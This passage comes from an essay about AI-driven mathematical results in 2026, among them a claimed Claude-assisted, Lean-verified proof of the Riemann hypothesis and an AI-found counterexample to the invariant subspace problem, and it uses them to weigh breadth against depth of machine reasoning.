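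The difficulty with the ordinary primes is that multiplicity involves derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that the decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate multiplicity with *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function into another whose symmetries belong to a different group. Number theorists have used these lifts since the 1970s. Claude proposed a chain of them, each imitating one more unit of multiplicity. For a weighted sum over the primes up to $X$, the chain would have about $\sqrt X$ lifts.

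In his announcement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge predicts that the suggestion to use a chain of about $\sqrt X$ lifts will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also asks what else the length could have been. Both reactions make sense. The analogy with Stepanov suggests a square root, since his multiplicity is about $\sqrt q$. But when $X$ is a trillion, the chain has about a million lifts, and someone still has to show that the estimates hold through all of them.

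The work took about six weeks. Alpöge had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student. By his account, he and Claude had combined two ideas in a simplified setting, and he then guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. From that point Claude went far ahead of him, and Maier notes that Alpöge has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. In March, Tao had thought that clever people with extremely powerful AI tools might solve a problem like this one, which is more or less what happened. However, he expected people to contribute the depth, whereas Alpöge contributed much of the direction and Claude did most of the difficult reasoning.

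Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. He did not release a paper because the prose version had grown to more than 250,000 pages. The code contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, accepted all of it, as did four independently written kernels. Volunteers confirmed that the final theorem is the Riemann hypothesis as already defined in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that they had full confidence in the proof.

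### Partial progress, passed from hand to hand

The history of the proof is directly relevant to Tao's claim that models can't build on partial progress. In August, Anthropic had described an earlier attempt in which staff asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed to do so but produced a smaller new result that extended earlier mathematicians' ideas. It wrote up the result and recommended that a number theorist check it. Alpöge and another Anthropic mathematician then examined the work.

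OpenAI released hundreds of results in early October, including two, both described in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, that approach the hypothesis from different sides. One ruled out *Landau–Siegel zeros*, hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that would badly disturb the expected behaviour of the primes. The other proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline, as Mowshowitz gives it, runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a determinant in Stepanov's style, to the full proof on 16 November. Alpöge had recognised the argument about Siegel zeros as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and he reached the rest by adding the multiplicity.

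One company's model found a partial result, a mathematician saw what it resembled, and another company's model helped take it much further. In Tao's terms, the models and the mathematician together grabbed a handhold partway up and climbed from there. Much of the memory of earlier work was in papers, code and Alpöge's head rather than in a single model, but human mathematicians rely on papers too, so it would be odd to hold this against the models. The August result is closer to what Tao had in mind, because the model itself identified something worth keeping in a failed attempt.

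### What was new in the Riemann proof

Most of the methods were old, including Stepanov's method, theta lifts between unitary groups, relative trace formulas and Iwasawa theory. Few number theorists know all of these well, and Alpöge himself says he has little mastery of some of the areas where the argument ended up. A system trained on the literature of all these areas would have had a large advantage over any one specialist, as the breadth answer predicts.

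Mathematicians began to shorten the argument within days. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a written version based on a shorter arrangement by Sernau, without referring to the Lean code. It relies only on published results, which shows only that the argument's starting points were known. Nearly all proofs begin from published theorems, and the novelty lies in the steps from those theorems to the conclusion. Here those steps include dozens of pages on theta identities, normalisation and estimates for the composed lifts.

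The number of lemmas is a poor measure of depth, because many of them don't build on one another and machine-written proofs tend to be wordy. Some definitions in the archive may also be true of everything, in which case a lemma that establishes them achieves nothing. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) addresses this with an independent build of the code and an audit of its dependencies. An empty definition partway through the proof would make some of the 819,000 lemmas useless, but it couldn't make the final theorem false, because the kernels check every step up to a conclusion in standard terms.

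Tao had suggested a better way to look for new ideas in a proof like this. Since Lean separates the steps exactly, people can examine each lemma on its own, set aside those that look standard and study the rest. They can also remove parts of the proof to see what breaks. This will take time because the proof has 17 million uncommented lines. As of late November, Williams thought it was impossible to tell whether the proof contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, was more surprised by the length of the prose version than by the announcement itself.

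By the criterion Tao gave in March, the proof did require a new connection between areas. But a system with broad expertise would also be expected to find new connections, so that criterion cannot separate breadth from depth. The length of the reasoning separates them better. Noticing that theta lifts might play the part of multiplicity takes wide reading and perhaps one inspired step. Making the idea work for a chain whose length grows with $X$ takes a great many more steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. The proof seems to have required both breadth and depth.

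The result on Siegel zeros is a clearer case, because its proof used much less machinery. Specialists, including Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, had tried for decades to rule these zeros out. After OpenAI published a proof, others kept simplifying it. Ben Green of Oxford found an especially elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model, and said he claimed no human originality. Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened the proof to three pages by aiming for more elementary classical tools.

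If three pages of classical tools are enough, the specialists were probably not held back by a lack of reading. This comes close to the test of depth set out at the beginning, a conclusion that authors missed even though they had the relevant facts. But a three-page proof doesn't contain many dependent steps. The hard part was choosing the right ones from an enormous number of plausible steps. People would ordinarily call that insight, though a fast system that can test many possibilities might get the same result by search. Defining depth as the number of steps in the finished argument leaves out the difficulty of finding them.

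It would be easier to tell whether the proofs contain new ideas if the companies described how their systems arrived at them. Huiberts (2026), in *This is normal bad work*, complained in October that mathematicians have a duty to explain which steps of a proof are new and which are well known, and that OpenAI's write-ups don't attribute ideas properly. She counted 372 results in 719 files, while Williams gives the number of significant results as 706. Without attribution, a specialist has to reconstruct where a proof's ideas came from to judge whether it is novel.

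### An operator with no invariant subspace

The result with the least human direction came on 2 December. A *Hilbert space* is a space, possibly with infinitely many dimensions, in which lengths and angles are defined. A *bounded operator* is a linear map from the space to itself that stretches no vector by more than a fixed factor. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a complex Hilbert space with a countably infinite number of dimensions maps some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself.

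For example, take infinite lists of numbers and let $T$ move every entry one place to the right, putting a zero in front. The lists that begin with a zero form an invariant subspace, since shifting one of them gives another. For an operator to have no such subspace, one needs something very strong. Starting from any nonzero vector $v$, the combinations of

$$v,\;Tv,\;T^2v,\;T^3v,\dots$$

have to come as close as one likes to every vector in the space. If they didn't for some $v$, the vectors they could approach would form an invariant subspace.

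Anthropic published an operator that is a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that Anthropic's paper and Lean proof credit the argument to an internal Claude research model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and improved its presentation. The auditors rebuilt the Lean proof, checked it with three proof-checking kernels, and confirmed that the theorem is about Hilbert spaces.

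Per Enflo and Charles Read had already built operators without invariant subspaces in the 1970s and 1980s, but on infinite-dimensional spaces that lack the geometry of a Hilbert space. The new operator is made of small shifting blocks, and shifts are a standard ingredient that Read also used. So the general strategy was available, and one could describe the result as an old kind of construction moved to a harder setting.

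But experts had known the old constructions for about 40 years, and the Hilbert space case had remained open. In 2023 Enflo, who knew those constructions as well as anyone, posted an argument that every operator on a Hilbert space has an invariant subspace. The counterexample shows that he was wrong. Knowing the earlier work was apparently not enough to solve the problem. Specialists have had only days to compare the counterexample with Enflo's and Read's methods, so it is too early to judge how new it is.

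### Who changed their minds

Opinion had begun to shift before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, came on 8 September. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a rival proof, then called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). The comparison is about who wins and doesn't imply that the machine had ideas, since Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions.

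The mathematician Kit Yates went further on 27 November, writing in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) that people would look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps their most difficult mental endeavour. Yates also suggested that it might be mathematics' "Move 37", a comparison that does concern originality. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played that move against Lee Sedol in 2016, and commentators first took it for a mistake but later admired it.

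On 5 November, when the full Riemann hypothesis was still open, Granville found the proof about Siegel zeros emotional because it was what he had really tried to do.

It is less clear whether Tao changed his mind about breadth and depth. He followed the autumn's results closely and published a sketch of the Siegel zero argument on 19 October. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, which was about 24 years too late. Forecasters on Metaculus also expected a later date. In July they expected a proof in the 2040s, and they later revised this to around 2035.

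On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Tao (2026) listed three new results in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. He ordered them by how "digested" they were, starting with a human-readable proof about fluids. This continues a theme of his July talk, where he said it isn't enough to generate and verify proofs that nobody understands. With this list, he neither retracted nor defended the March view.

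The claim that models mainly succeed on neglected problems was reasonable in March but no longer fits the results. After the announcement, Yudkowsky said that one could previously ask whether AI was just solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it, but that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. The claim about partial progress now needs heavy qualification. Tao's warning about selection is harder to dismiss, because companies still choose which results to announce, and readers can't tell from a list of successes how many attempts failed.

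### Beyond every author, but not by prediction alone

These systems reached conclusions that no author of their training text had reached. The definition of reasoning deeper than any author requires conclusions that no author *could* have reached, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis may not meet it. The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof of the generalised version, without AI, and had shown it to colleagues months earlier. Mowshowitz describes a 940-page manuscript that, by Masullo's own account, has problems and is far from ready. If someone repairs it, then at least one person could have proved the hypothesis alone. The Siegel zeros and the invariant subspace problem are better candidates because many able people tried for decades and failed, although their failures don't prove that they could never have succeeded.

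These proofs already go far beyond what a system would need to produce if it only had to match the people who wrote its training text. A predictor that only pooled what mathematicians had published would have had the ingredients of these proofs but not the long arguments that connect them. Hassabis's test requires something similar in physics, though no proof checker could have confirmed that Einstein was right.

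That difference also limits what we can learn about text prediction from the proofs. The systems behind them had extensive reinforcement learning, whose contribution researchers still dispute. They could also work for days or weeks and check their steps in Lean. Because Lean never accepts a false step, a system that rarely succeeds can discard its failures and build on the steps that pass. The models learned theta lifts and Stepanov's method from text prediction, and probably most of the individual reasoning steps too. Text prediction may also have contributed the crucial ideas, but we can't tell from the finished proofs.

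AlphaGo allows a more direct measurement. Its network trained to predict human moves gave Move 37 a probability of about one in 10,000, but search and reinforcement learning led the program to play it. The equivalent test for the Riemann hypothesis would be to give Claude's base model everything Alpöge and Claude had worked out by mid-October and measure the probability it assigns to a chain of $\sqrt X$ theta lifts. Only Anthropic could run that test, because it doesn't release its base models.
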